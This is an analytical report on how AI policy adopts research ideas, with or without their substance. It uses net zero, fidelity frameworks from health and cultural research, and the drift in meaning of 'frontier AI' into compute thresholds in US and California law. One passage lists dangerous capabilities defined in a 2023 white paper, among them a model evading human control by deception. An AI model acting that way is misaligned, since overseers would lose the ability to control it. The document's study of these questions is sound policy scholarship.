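# Fidelity of adoption when AI policy takes up a label without its substance

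## Terms, ideas and the ways policy can take them up

"Net zero" started as a term in climate science. In 2005 the Oxford physicist Myles Allen introduced the idea of a finite carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that humanity can emit for a given amount of warming. It follows that warming stops only when net emissions reach zero, and six papers in 2009 set out the science. Governments and companies have since made net zero a target, but "achieving 'net zero' no longer means what we meant by it," Allen said in Bloomberg's *Scientists Behind 'Net Zero' Concept Say Nations Are Getting It Wrong*. Governments and companies increasingly offset their fossil-fuel emissions with the carbon that forests and oceans absorb anyway, which the original definition did not count, according to the University of Oxford's *Redefining net zero will not stop global warming, new study shows* (2024). A country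 that counts this way can appear to reach net zero while it still adds to global warming.

After "net zero" took on a looser meaning, the scientists coined another term, "geological net zero", for what they had originally meant. In *Geological Net Zero and the need for disaggregated accounting for carbon sinks*, Allen and Jenkins (2025) call for one tonne of carbon dioxide to go back into the solid Earth for every tonne that still comes from fossil sources. Allen insists that this is what the group had in mind in the late 2000s, not a new target.

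A government that adopts net zero adopts the phrase and often makes some real cuts in emissions. Whether it has also adopted the scientists' idea depends on its accounting rules.

Within a few years, governments and AI companies have adopted terms, tests and whole institutions that a fairly small community of researchers first proposed, and several of these changed as they were adopted. Fidelity of adoption is the degree to which the adopted version keeps the parts of the original that matter for a stated purpose. Judging it requires knowing what the original idea was, where it was adopted and under what name.

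### Strategic ideas and their routes into policy

A strategic idea in AI governance is a claim or proposal about how a society should handle advanced AI. Some are claims about risk, such as the claim that nobody can judge the dangers of a general-purpose model from one use of it. Others are rules, such as a duty on developers to report serious incidents. An idea can also be a method, like the safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context), or an institution, like a state body that tests models before release.

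Such ideas tend to come in groups. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary, describes a "strategic approach" as a cluster of views: assumptions about the problem, a picture of what solving it would look like, historical analogies, and intermediate goals that lead to near-term proposals. A legislator deals mostly with the proposals and can adopt one without sharing, or even knowing, the assumptions behind it.

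Two of the best-documented adopters are in Europe. The UK's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the science department, researches and tests advanced AI. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies share their models. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the European Union's general law on AI. It sets duties according to risk, with separate duties for the makers of general-purpose models, who can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice.

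Many of the ideas about extreme risk come from a few closely connected organisations. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace them to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, whose members wrote most of the early influential articles. Funding followed, mainly from the foundation Open Philanthropy, which had made about $330 million in grants to the field by 2023. People also moved between organisations. For example, Dario Amodei, who at one time led safety work at OpenAI, left to found the rival company Anthropic.

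Campos and Schiff also hold that the two institutes' concepts are now in active use in policy, including "alignment" (matching an AI system's behaviour to human goals) and "corrigibility" (the property that lets people correct a system or shut it down). Their evidence on the policy side is that governments have held AI safety workshops and that the United States set up an AI Safety Institute. This is good evidence that the word "safety" and a type of institution have spread, but it doesn't show whether officials in those bodies mean by "alignment" what the early researchers meant.

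Ideas from the research community move most directly into companies. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), Anthropic published the first company policy of its kind for severe AI risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and developed it with METR, a research group that evaluates models. Researchers also take jobs in government, and the UK institute has recruited heavily among technical specialists. Other ideas reach policy texts through international organisations, which often mediate between research and policy, according to a study of citations in AI policy documents reported by Information Matters.

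Ideas enter legislation more slowly, as the AI Act shows. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI by its uses. That August the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced technology, warned in a public consultation that the draft did not address general-purpose AI. In November the Slovenian presidency of the Council, where the member states negotiate, suggested that such systems might need separate treatment. The institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (May 2022) made proposals for specific articles. The Council agreed on some obligations in late 2022, the European Parliament added a tiered regime for "foundation models" in June 2023, and negotiators settled the final structure that December.

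This chronology comes largely from *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026), written by the Future of Life Institute's own head of European policy. Other groups gave the same warning in 2021, and Uuk says the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made the problem politically impossible to ignore. The order of events fits the claim that the non-profit influenced the law, but it cannot show how much of the final law resulted from its papers.

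*Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) attributes the AI safety community's policy successes partly to practical, modular proposals that fit into existing regulation. Modular proposals are easier to adopt, but policymakers can also more easily adopt only parts of them, which may be a drawback.

### Label, substance, uptake and baseline

This report uses four terms to compare an idea with its adopted version. The label is the word or phrase by which people know the idea. The substance is the set of claims, requirements and procedures that the label stood for in a stated original source. Uptake is the appearance of the idea in a law, code, institution or company policy, with or without its label. The baseline is the version of the idea that the adopted version is compared with.

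In the climate case, the label is "net zero", the substance is a balance of emissions and removals that excludes natural sinks, and the uptake is the many national and corporate targets. The baseline for judging fidelity should be the 2009 papers. Allen's statements about what the group meant came some fifteen years later, from an interested party, and a sceptic could fairly ask to check them against those papers.

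AI governance often lacks an original text of that kind. LawAI's review found 101 definitions for 69 terms for advanced AI. The legal texts differ as well, as Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, in *Lineage Entries*, show for the idea that models with broad abilities need rules of their own:

- The AI Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition contains no number.
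- The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the same phrase add an indicative threshold. The model should have taken more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train, and it should generate language, images or video. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside, however much computing went into it.
- The US executive order of 2023, since revoked, spoke of a "dual-use foundation model". It required tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and also strong performance, actual or easily attainable, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health.

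Someone who complains that the EU "narrowed" the idea has to name the text they are comparing the Act with. The Act's definition is broader than the American order's, since it covers models that pose no serious risk.

Even exact wording can fail to capture the substance of a rule. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", with the aim of keeping them out of space. The Soviet Union then developed a system that could position nuclear weapons in space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit. LawAI uses the case to illustrate "governance misspecification", where the term in a rule is a poor stand-in for the rule's purpose. It also warns that courts in many countries read legal terms in their ordinary meaning, so a judge may understand "frontier AI" quite differently from the experts who brought the phrase into the debate.

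### Four combinations

A policy can adopt both the label and the substance of an idea, the label alone, the substance alone, or neither. Suppose campaigners propose a "living wage" for town employees, defined as a minimum hourly rate that an independent body recalculates every year from the local cost of rent, food and transport. Four towns respond, each in a different one of these ways.

| Label | Substance | What the town does |
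|---|---|---|
| Adopted | Adopted | Ashford pays a "living wage" and lets the independent body reset it each year |
| Adopted | Not adopted | Burford renames its existing minimum rate the "living wage" and leaves the amount alone |
| Not adopted | Adopted | Carford introduces a "fair pay floor", which the independent body resets each year from the same costs |
| Not adopted | Not adopted | Denford keeps its old pay scale under its old name |

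The towns are invented, and real cases are messier. *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, from the International Bar Association, explains that "foundation models" became "general-purpose AI models" in the Act. This looks like Carford in that the class of models is much the same, but the duties also changed. Lenhart and colleagues report that the Parliament had wanted public disclosures for all foundation models regardless of risk category, while the final law has a basic set of duties for most models and a heavier set for those that pose systemic risk. Because one part of a proposal can survive under a new label while another part changes, the table works best on one component of an idea at a time.

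### What a count of mentions misses

Funders and researchers want to know whether their work has had influence, but direct evidence is scarce in this field. An environmental group can measure water quality or carbon emissions, but people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe have no comparable measure, because the event is rare or has never happened. If it doesn't happen, it is hard to tell whose work prevented it. Campos and Schiff conclude that grantmakers must rely on indirect indicators. Mentions in laws and citations in government reports are tempting indicators because they are public and a computer can count them.

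Of the four towns, such a count records Ashford and Burford as successes and misses Carford. The total of two is correct, but one of the towns counted has changed only a word. A campaign that relied on this number would end up promoting the phrase and neglecting the yearly recalculation.

Something similar happens with citations. *From Evidence to Impact* (Distel, Grimpe and Poetz, 2026) used language-processing software to compare the text of clinical guidelines on diabetes with their reference lists. It found that "token citations", where a study is formally referenced but not credited in the text, were pervasive, as were "hidden citations", where the text credits research without a formal reference. Hidden citations were associated with the research's impact on patients and caregivers, measured using expert ratings, while token citations were associated with scientific impact. Counting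 only formal references would therefore have favoured work that other scientists already cited often over some of the work that helped patients.

These correlations come from one branch of medicine, and their details may not carry over to AI. But guideline writers routinely cite their sources and drafters of statutes rarely do, so formal citations are probably even less informative about the origins of an AI law.

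Citations also reveal little about the quality of the cited work. Social Science Space's *The risks of using research based evidence in policymaking* (2023) discusses "Growth in a Time of Debt", an economics paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff on public debt and growth. Critics at Amherst published a damaging re-analysis in 2013, yet policy documents were still citing the paper almost a decade later. Some may have cited it to disagree, but finding out would require reading each passage. The literature reviewed in *Quantifying the Relevance of Youth Research Cited in the US Policy Documents* (2025) also describes "symbolic" use, in which policymakers select research that favours their political standpoint.

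The databases also have limits. Overton, whose database links policy documents to the research they cite, calls policy citations "one narrow measure of evidence use". Its definition of a policy document includes briefs from think tanks, which do not make policy, so a count can be high even if no government has acted. Most of the documents contain no scholarly references, so a count of zero proves little either. When an official cites an international organisation's report, a simple count misses the researchers behind that report. Mentions are a reasonable way to find places where an idea may have arrived, but somebody then has to read the text and compare it with the baseline.

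### Five kinds of alteration

Such comparisons turn up different kinds of change, and a single idea can undergo several of them:

- Meaning drift: the label stays the same while the thing it refers to changes, as with "net zero".
- Incomplete transfer: an adopter borrows some features of a practice but leaves behind others on which its success depended.
- Relabelling: the name changes, whatever happens to the work under it, as when the UK institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in 2025.
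- Dilution: a proposal's requirements grow weaker between a baseline text and the adopted text, for example from one draft of a code to the next.
- Decoupling: an organisation formally adopts one thing and does another.

An altered idea may be as good as the original or better, though some of these names sound like accusations. Adopters have to fit an idea to their own laws, budgets and institutions, which policy scholars call translation. The senior guideline writers whom Distel, Grimpe and Poetz interviewed gave the need for local adaptation as one reason for the way they used research. A diabetes guideline that copied its sources exactly and ignored local conditions would be more faithful but might well leave patients worse off.

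## What makes an adopted idea faithful to the original

### Why ideas lose detail as they spread

An idea can lose detail before any policymaker adapts it. Vaughan (2017), in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, compares this loss to the game of telephone, in which children whisper a message down a line and the last child announces something quite different. If the players wrote the message down, bad handwriting would cause a few errors, while forwarding it by email would probably give the last player an exact copy. Ways of communicating therefore range from those that keep almost nothing of a message to those that keep almost all of it.

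Vaughan wrote this for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports a movement to find the most effective ways to do good. People had usually heard the movement's message but missed the reasoning behind it. Vaughan's main example is "earning to give", the idea that some people can do more good by taking a well-paid job and donating part of the salary than by working for a charity. Whether this is true for a given person depends, among other things, on what they are comparatively good at, what skills the job would teach them and who would otherwise take it. One early promoter worked through such questions in a fifteen-page philosophy paper, and a colleague wrote a hundred-page thesis. When promoters gave the mass media a simpler version, the headlines included "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

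Vaughan judges a channel by four components: breadth (how many ideas it has room for), depth (how much nuance it allows), environment (whether people there are likely to change their minds) and feedback (whether the speaker can correct the message over time). A heated political argument on Twitter does badly on all four, while a long conversation in person does well. The Centre therefore moved away from mass media and towards books, podcasts and conferences.

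*Why we're getting the fidelity model wrong*, a published reply, accepts the model but argues that organisations have misapplied it by staying off social media. If an organisation is silent there, other people will still discuss its ideas, and newcomers will meet what the reply calls an "almost you", a version put together by friends, strangers and critics. If the organisation doesn't write a short post, somebody who understands the idea less well often will. The reply is labelled an unfinished draft and draws on its author's years of campaigning, but Vaughan's case rests on examples too. The same argument applies to policy, where a two-page briefing for a minister is a poor channel, but if the researchers refuse to write it, someone else probably will.

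Neither piece settles what a good copy is. A forwarded email preserves every word of a message, but a phrase can keep its wording and lose much of its meaning, as "earning to give" did. The invented town of Burford also copied a label exactly when it renamed its old minimum rate a "living wage".

### Similar in what respect?

Charbonneau (2019), in *Understanding Cultural Fidelity*, found the same looseness in cultural evolution, the study of how traditions last and change as people learn them from one another. Many researchers believe that only humans build ever more complex technologies because only humans copy each other accurately enough, but they rarely explain how to measure accuracy. A figure in one prominent book ranks humans above other species on a scale of fidelity without giving any values.

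Charbonneau, a philosopher, distinguishes three concepts that researchers call "fidelity":

- Episodic fidelity is the similarity between what the source does and what the learner does after one episode of learning, for example between a master's pot and an apprentice's.
- Propensity fidelity is the tendency of a way of learning to produce close copies. Researchers commonly rate imitation, which copies both the actions and the result, above emulation, which copies only the result.
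- Generalized fidelity is a single overall degree that a way of learning, or a whole species, is supposed to have whatever it transmits.

Charbonneau does not object to the first two. But generalized fidelity makes sense only if each way of learning has exactly one degree of fidelity, a common scale can measure all of them, and the degree stays the same from one tradition to another. He argues that all three conditions fail.

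Any two things are alike and unlike in countless ways, so a comparison is meaningless until somebody decides which properties are relevant. Charbonneau calls this the relevance problem. Suppose one person learns from another to crack nuts with a rock. Both face north, but one sits and the other stands, their rocks differ in weight and colour, and one does it in June and the other in October. Intuitively, the rock matters and the compass direction doesn't, but intuitions differ between investigators, and nobody can directly observe which details the learner took in.

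His solution is to judge fidelity by the features relevant to the investigator's question. An archaeologist studying how pottery developed as a means of carrying liquids compares the material and shape of two pots, while one studying decoration compares their painted patterns. The first may judge one pot a faithful copy of the other, and the second may judge it a poor copy, without contradicting each other. Fidelity also depends on the level of detail. Researchers have compared versions of Little Red Riding Hood by the sequence of events, by 72 separate plot elements and word by word, and two versions can share a plot but have few sentences in common.

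Even careful measurements may not be comparable. Linguists count the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one word into another, while archaeologists measure the shape of an arrowhead in centimetres and degrees. In one laboratory study, people rated the similarity of spaghetti towers from one to seven. No number of spelling changes equals a six-degree difference in an arrowhead's notch, because the two measures have different dimensions. Numerical scores for altered policies have the same problem, since delaying a deadline by six months and dropping an audit have no common unit.

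Which way of learning is most faithful also depends on the task. Researchers built a puzzle box that opens by lifting or sliding its door. If they record only whether a learner lifts or slides the door, emulation is as faithful as imitation. Imitation does better when the steps towards a result aren't obvious. With stone tools, imitation can do worse because every piece of stone is different. An apprentice who repeats the master's exact blows will probably spoil the tool, while one who learns the purpose of each stage and adjusts the blows will produce something much closer to the original.

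Vaughan's continuum ranks channels without regard to the idea they carry, so it is a claim about generalized fidelity and has the same weakness. A tweet can accurately report the 10²³ training operations that the European Commission's guidelines use as an indicative criterion for a general-purpose model, but it has no room to explain why models are measured by computing power. For cultural evolution, Charbonneau suggests the more modest approach of comparing two ways of learning on the same tradition, repeating this for many traditions, and reporting which one usually produces the closer copy. A similar approach would work for channels.

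Fidelity therefore always depends on a purpose. Charbonneau had explanatory purposes in mind, but the reasoning applies equally to practical ones. If the purpose of the living-wage campaign is to make the phrase familiar to voters, Burford has served it well and Carford, which adopted the yearly recalculation but called it a "fair pay floor", has not. If the purpose is that town employees can afford rent and food, the reverse is true. Some adopters will try to pick a purpose that flatters them. But once they have stated it, whether the adopted version serves that purpose is a question of fact, and other people can openly challenge the choice of purpose.

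### Adherence and essential components

Health researchers have had to make fidelity measurable, and they usually have an advantage over students of policy because the designers of a programme write a manual. *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity* (Carroll, Patterson and colleagues, 2007) reviewed earlier work on whether staff deliver programmes as the designers intended. Previous authors had listed five aspects of fidelity and disagreed about whether evaluators should measure one of them or all. Carroll and colleagues gave the aspects different roles, with adherence as the measure of fidelity. Adherence has four parts, which also apply to a policy such as Ashford's living wage.

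| Part of adherence | In a health programme | In Ashford's living wage |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do participants receive the treatment, skills or knowledge in the manual? | Does the independent body calculate the wage from local rent, food and transport? |
| Coverage | Does everyone who should take part do so? | Does every town employee receive it? |
| Frequency | Do sessions take place as often as the manual prescribes? | Does the body reset the wage every year? |
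| Duration | Does the programme run for the full length? | Does the rule stay in force after the first year? |

Measuring these takes work. For a thirteen-session parenting programme for stepfamilies, trained coders watched videotapes and scored how closely the sessions followed the model. At a residential centre for teenagers with drug problems, staff logged the hours of each service, which came to about half of what the model required.

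Carroll and colleagues treat a second group of factors as moderators, which raise or lower adherence but aren't part of it. These are the complexity of the programme, the support available (manuals, training, feedback), the quality of delivery and the response of the people involved, including those who deliver the programme. Teachers who disliked a drug-prevention course, for example, tended to follow it less closely. The evidence for the moderators is uneven, and Carroll and colleagues say that no study had yet measured how much support strategies help. Still, it is useful to separate a loss of adherence from its cause, because the same loss can need different remedies. A ministry might drop an inspection requirement because it can't find inspectors, or because companies lobbied against it.

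Carroll and colleagues allow adopters to change a programme locally as long as they keep its essential components, the parts without which it cannot be expected to have its intended effect. One way to identify these components is to ask the designers, but Carroll and colleagues prefer component analysis, in which researchers compare data on fidelity and outcomes from several studies of one programme to work out which parts, or combinations of parts, affect the outcomes. Until somebody has done this analysis, they advise implementing the whole programme faithfully.

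They also warn that outcome data alone cannot show why a programme had no effect. The idea may be bad, or the staff may never have properly carried it out. Evaluators call it a Type III error to blame the idea when the programme was not properly carried out. Suppose economists survey towns with a "living wage" and include Burford, where employees still can't pay their rent. The economists would be wrong to count this as evidence against living wages, because Burford never tried them.

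Some evidence suggests that fidelity affects results. In two studies of schemes that help people with mental illness find jobs, employment outcomes were weakest where the schemes were poorly implemented. In a parenting programme, parents improved much more where delivery followed the model closely. But sites that follow a manual well may also have better staff or easier clients, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of fidelity.

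Not all the evidence favours strict fidelity. *A Partnership Among Local Public Health Agencies, Elementary Schools, and a University* describes an American programme against childhood obesity in which facilitators guided school task forces through a set process. Higher fidelity to the process was not associated with better outcomes, and some task force members thought the strictest facilitators were inflexible. The programme had encouraged facilitators to depart from the guide as long as they kept its critical activities. That fits the idea of essential components but doesn't test it, since a test would need some schools that dropped those activities. *Focusing on fidelity*, a 2020 review of trials that try to change health behaviour, calls the evidence inconclusive on whether adaptation helps, harms or makes no difference, so neither strictness nor adaptation has good support as a general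 rule.

How faithfully an idea is adopted depends partly on how the original is written. Carroll and colleagues cite a study in which Dutch family doctors were almost twice as likely to follow detailed, clear recommendations as vague ones. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* gives the figures as 67% and 35%. The doctors reported their own behaviour, and clear recommendations may concern easier matters. But in an experiment cited in the same review, which used written descriptions of patients with back pain, specific guidelines led to more appropriate orders for tests, and fewer inappropriate ones, than vague guidelines did.

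Researchers who propose a rule in vague terms will also have trouble showing later that anyone diluted it. A doctor who must offer a treatment "if clinically appropriate" can hardly fail to comply, and the same is true of a company that promises "appropriate safeguards".

### Firm on function, flexible on form

Since 2007, health researchers have become more tolerant of adaptation, which makes it harder to say what counts as faithful delivery. Albers, Verweij and colleagues (2024) use two of their own trials to discuss this problem in *Firm, yet flexible*.

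The first trial, in 16 Swiss intensive care units, tests a service in which specially trained nurses support the families of critically ill patients. The nurses adjust what they do and how often they meet to suit each family, but they must provide a set minimum, because otherwise the researchers would not know what they were testing. The minimum is five contacts within a specified period, which together cover building a relationship with the family, supporting it through conversations and holding meetings about the patient's care.

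The second trial covers 24 hospitals in Europe that are trying to reduce infections. It partly tests tailoring, in which each hospital designs its own way of introducing new practices. Albers and colleagues assess fidelity by looking at the local team's reasoning, specifically whether it identified obstacles in advance and chose a measure to deal with each one. Matching actions would not show fidelity, because two hospitals that did exactly the same thing might both be failing to tailor. A team that lists measures without linking them to obstacles has not followed the method, even if its list is original.

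The trial distinguishes a component's function, which is what it is there to achieve, from its form, which is the particular activity that achieves it. Identifying obstacles is a function, for example, and hospitals can do it through staff meetings, surveys or interviews. Under the American standards in *Improving Comparative Effectiveness Research of Complex Health Interventions*, researchers should likewise describe both function and form. One example in the standards is a diabetes programme whose core function is for patients and clinicians to communicate about blood sugar readings taken at home. They could do this through a weekly phone call or an app. The apprentice toolmaker who learns the purpose of each stage, rather than the exact blows, also keeps the function and varies the form.

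For policy, comparing what measures do works much better than comparing their texts, because legal systems rarely have the same forms available. A proposal might call for an independent agency to inspect AI developers. One country could give the job to a strong existing regulator without losing anything that matters, while another could set up the agency but give it no right to enter developers' premises.

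A function can be described so generally, however, that anything fits it. If the function of a proposal is "to make AI safer", almost every AI policy is faithful to it. *Recovery Colleges or Something Different?*, a 2025 Dutch study, raises this problem for Recovery Colleges, which offer mental health courses that people with experience of illness help to create. Local creation is central to the philosophy, so variety between colleges is not a defect. The study's question is whether such a flexible model still has limits beyond which a college is something else. A workable test is to try to describe a version that keeps the name but lacks the function. If no such version is conceivable, the function has been described too loosely to judge anything by.

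Albers and colleagues concede that deciding which functions of a new programme are essential takes some subjective judgement, because there is little evidence on which components work. They recommend that researchers explain how each component is supposed to produce the result, so that others can see the assumptions and revise them. They add that a component may be essential in one setting and adjustable in another.

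Essential components are harder to identify in AI governance than in health care. Component analysis needs many adoptions of one programme and an outcome that researchers can count, such as jobs found. Most AI policies have only a handful of adopters, and the catastrophes that some aim to prevent have not happened. Claims about essential components will therefore mostly have to rest on arguments and on experience from other industries, and they deserve less confidence than a tested finding about a parenting course.

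### Translation and failure

Some scholars of public policy would reject judging adopted policies by their fidelity to the original. Stone (2017), in *Understanding the transfer of policy failure*, criticises the idea that a policy is a package one country sends to another, where it either takes hold or doesn't. Policies seldom arrive whole, because consultants, think tanks and officials reinterpret them on the way and the receiving government combines them with what it already has. China, for instance, has a tradition of adding foreign and domestic ideas piece by piece to existing institutions. Stone prefers to call this process translation, and argues that divergence is normal, that errors are part of how governments learn, and that talk of "failed policy transfer" belongs in "the dustbin".

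Much of this is right. If nearly every policy changes when others adopt it, exact copying can't be the standard, because nearly every adoption would fail. In *Made to Fit*, the management scholars Ansari, Fiss and Zajac (2010) reach a similar view of business practices, few of which spread unchanged.

A faithful copy of a policy isn't necessarily a good policy. Stone gives the example of performance pay in government, which the United States introduced for federal employees in 1978, following private business. Assessments have found it largely unsuccessful in the US, but governments in Europe and Australia went on to adopt it. An evaluator could rate those adoptions highly for fidelity and still advise against them. Ansari and colleagues chose the word "fidelity" over "accuracy" partly because it doesn't imply that the original is the better version.

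But Stone's article also contains a case that translation doesn't explain away. In the late twentieth century the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund pressed borrowing countries to privatise state companies. The benefits of privatisation depended heavily on the rule of law, especially secure property rights, which many of those countries lacked and had no time to develop. In many of them, corruption spread instead. Stone introduces the case as an example of what the political scientists Dolowitz and Marsh call incomplete and inappropriate transfer, but later abandons such terms.

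This case is hard to discuss without them or some equivalent. Something the results depended on was missing, and people suffered for it. A government can learn from the error, as Stone hopes, only if it can say what the error was, and for that it needs some account of what the policy required to work. But the case also supports Stone. The lenders applied one model everywhere and were careless about what made it work, and more adaptation to local conditions might have exposed the missing legal foundations sooner.

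Stone could also reply that experts don't decide neutrally which parts are essential. Governments and lenders often choose the lessons that suit them, and the parties to a policy want different things from it. A finance ministry that privatises to raise cash may be content with a sale that leaves consumers facing a monopoly. The word "failure" therefore needs care, because it assumes that everyone shares the same purpose. But this reply doesn't undermine the narrower claim that the sale left out competition and that lower prices depended on it, because even a ministry that never wanted lower prices can agree with that.

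So Stone's argument shows that we shouldn't require exact copies or assume that the source knows best. But losing an essential component is still a loss for anyone who shares the purpose it served.

### A working definition

Fidelity is the degree to which an adopted version keeps the components of a stated baseline that are essential for a stated purpose. A judgement of fidelity is incomplete without the baseline, the purpose and the essential components. When any of these is left unstated, two people may disagree about a policy only because they assume different baselines, purposes or essential components.

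The choice of baseline matters most when an idea goes through many versions. Ansari and colleagues compare each version of a practice with the one before it. By that method, each change can look small as a proposal becomes a bill, a law and then a set of guidelines, even if the guidelines end up far from the proposal. Comparing the guidelines with the original proposal would show the total change, while comparing successive drafts would show where it happened.

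The purpose used to judge an adopted idea should be specific enough that the adopted version could fail to serve it. It need not be the original researchers' purpose, but whoever makes the judgement should say whose it is. Net zero does well if the purpose is to get governments to set climate targets at all, and less well if the purpose is to end warming, as the scientists intended.

Calling a component essential is a claim about cause and effect, and it needs a reason. The reason for leaving natural sinks out of net zero is close to arithmetic, because counting them changes a country's accounts but not the atmosphere. Few proposals in AI governance have such a strong reason behind them, and the weaker the reason, the more tentative any verdict on fidelity has to be.

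## How the meaning of "frontier AI" changed

Researchers published a definition of "frontier AI" in 2023, and governments and companies have since used the phrase for several different groups of models. This is meaning drift, which also happened to "net zero".

A label can drift because somebody redefines it, or because the world changes and the same definition comes to cover different things. LawAI gives an example of the second kind, coverage drift, from the 1990s, when American export controls set a threshold for "high-performance computers" at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so fast that officials had to update the figure six times within a decade. A reader can find a redefinition by comparing two texts, but coverage drift doesn't change the text, so somebody has to check which machines or models the words now describe.

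### A definition based on danger

The phrase "frontier AI" was in use before it had a definition. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post on the term's origins, found the first clear uses in a news database around 2018, several of them from China. In March 2018, *China Daily* reported that the country's science minister wanted experts to tackle "key and frontier AI-related science issues". A month later, a trade magazine wrote that China led in "frontier AI research such as deep learning". In these reports, "frontier" is an ordinary adjective meaning "pioneering" and describes research, not a class of models.

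In July 2023, the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) gave "frontier AI" a more specific meaning. It defined a frontier AI model as a highly capable foundation model that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". A foundation model is one trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, causing catastrophic harm through cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception.

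The definition excludes narrow systems, even dangerous ones, such as a program that only designs toxic molecules. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted rules would suit such programs better. The definition covers models that "could" have dangerous capabilities because the safety standards and oversight they proposed would partly apply before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous. They didn't think any model then in use had such capabilities, but they considered it prudent to assume that the next generation could.

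Researchers had only recently added danger to the definition of frontier AI. In a footnote to their July 2023 paper, Anderljung and colleagues quote an earlier definition, under which a model had to be "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models" and to differ from other models in scale, design or abilities. A harmless model could meet that definition, because it only compared models with one another. Later definitions dropped the element of danger found in the July 2023 paper, but some of them were returning to the earlier sense.

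*Regulating the AI Frontier*, published that October by the Georgetown research centre CSET, pointed out that a definition based on risk doesn't match the everyday meaning of "frontier", because over time it will include models far behind the state of the art. But severe risk was the original reason for regulating these models.

### Relative definitions and the dispute over who coined the term

Later in July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safe development. As Making Science Public records, the Forum defined frontier models as large-scale models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" and can perform a wide variety of tasks. The Forum mentioned danger in its aims but not in this definition. Read literally, the definition also excludes every existing model, since none can exceed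 the capabilities of the most advanced among them.

The British government at first kept danger in its definition of "frontier AI". It had announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and by September had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. According to the announcement, the new term meant highly capable foundation models that "could have dangerous capabilities that are sufficient to severely threaten public safety". This wording almost exactly matches that of GovAI's *Frontier AI Regulation*, a blog post in which three of the white paper's authors had presented their argument, so the government's adoption of the definition was highly faithful.

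Within two months the same government was using a relative definition. For the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, it defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models at the time. Adding "match" removed the oddity in the Forum's version. Although the summit was about the risks of frontier AI, a model no longer had to be potentially dangerous to qualify.

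The summit also started an argument about where the term came from. Jack Stilgoe, a responsible AI advocate who took part, complained in October that the government had "let the AI industry set the agenda" and that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, asked for his source and replied that the first proper definition he could find was in the July paper, most of whose authors did not work at OpenAI. Some of the paper's authors have written in Lawfare that they "introduced the term" for highly capable and potentially dangerous models.

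The phrase was in print by 2018, so neither OpenAI nor the white paper coined it. The paper's contribution was the definition based on danger. Stilgoe's larger complaint doesn't depend on who coined the phrase, and it has some support. Eight of the paper's 24 authors, including three of its six lead authors, listed an AI company or its research arm among their affiliations, and four of the eight listed OpenAI. The Bletchley wording is also much closer to the companies' definition than to the taskforce's. This resemblance is consistent with industry influence, but it cannot show who borrowed from whom.

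It fits less well with Stilgoe's other objection, that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary", because it was the companies' definition that left out danger. Events have also weakened that objection. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were limiting access to their latest models because of the models' capabilities in cyber offence and defence. But Stilgoe also wanted the summit to discuss people's actual hopes and fears for AI, and this complaint about priorities would stand even if all the dangers were real.

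### From danger to a number

Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their definition was too imprecise for regulation. In an appendix, they suggested ways a legislature might sharpen it, including a simple option of treating any foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, "for example, 10²⁶ FLOP" (floating-point operations), as potentially dangerous. Three months later, President Biden's executive order used the same figure.

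The order described a "dual-use foundation model" partly in terms of dangerous abilities, but a temporary definition based on training compute determined who had to report to the government. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, another LawAI paper, sets out that definition. Until the Commerce Department wrote a more detailed one, the duty to report applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

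California's legislators tried supplementing the compute threshold with other tests. The version of SB 1047 that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and also any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The performance test would have covered more models as training became more efficient. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced this test with a requirement that a model above the threshold also cost more than $100 million to train, which would have narrowed the category as computing became cheaper. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

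Its successor, SB 53, has neither addition. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statutory text, which defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Computing power the developer later uses for fine-tuning counts towards the total. The law places heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", defined as one whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, is above $500 million. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law takes effect on 1 January 2026.

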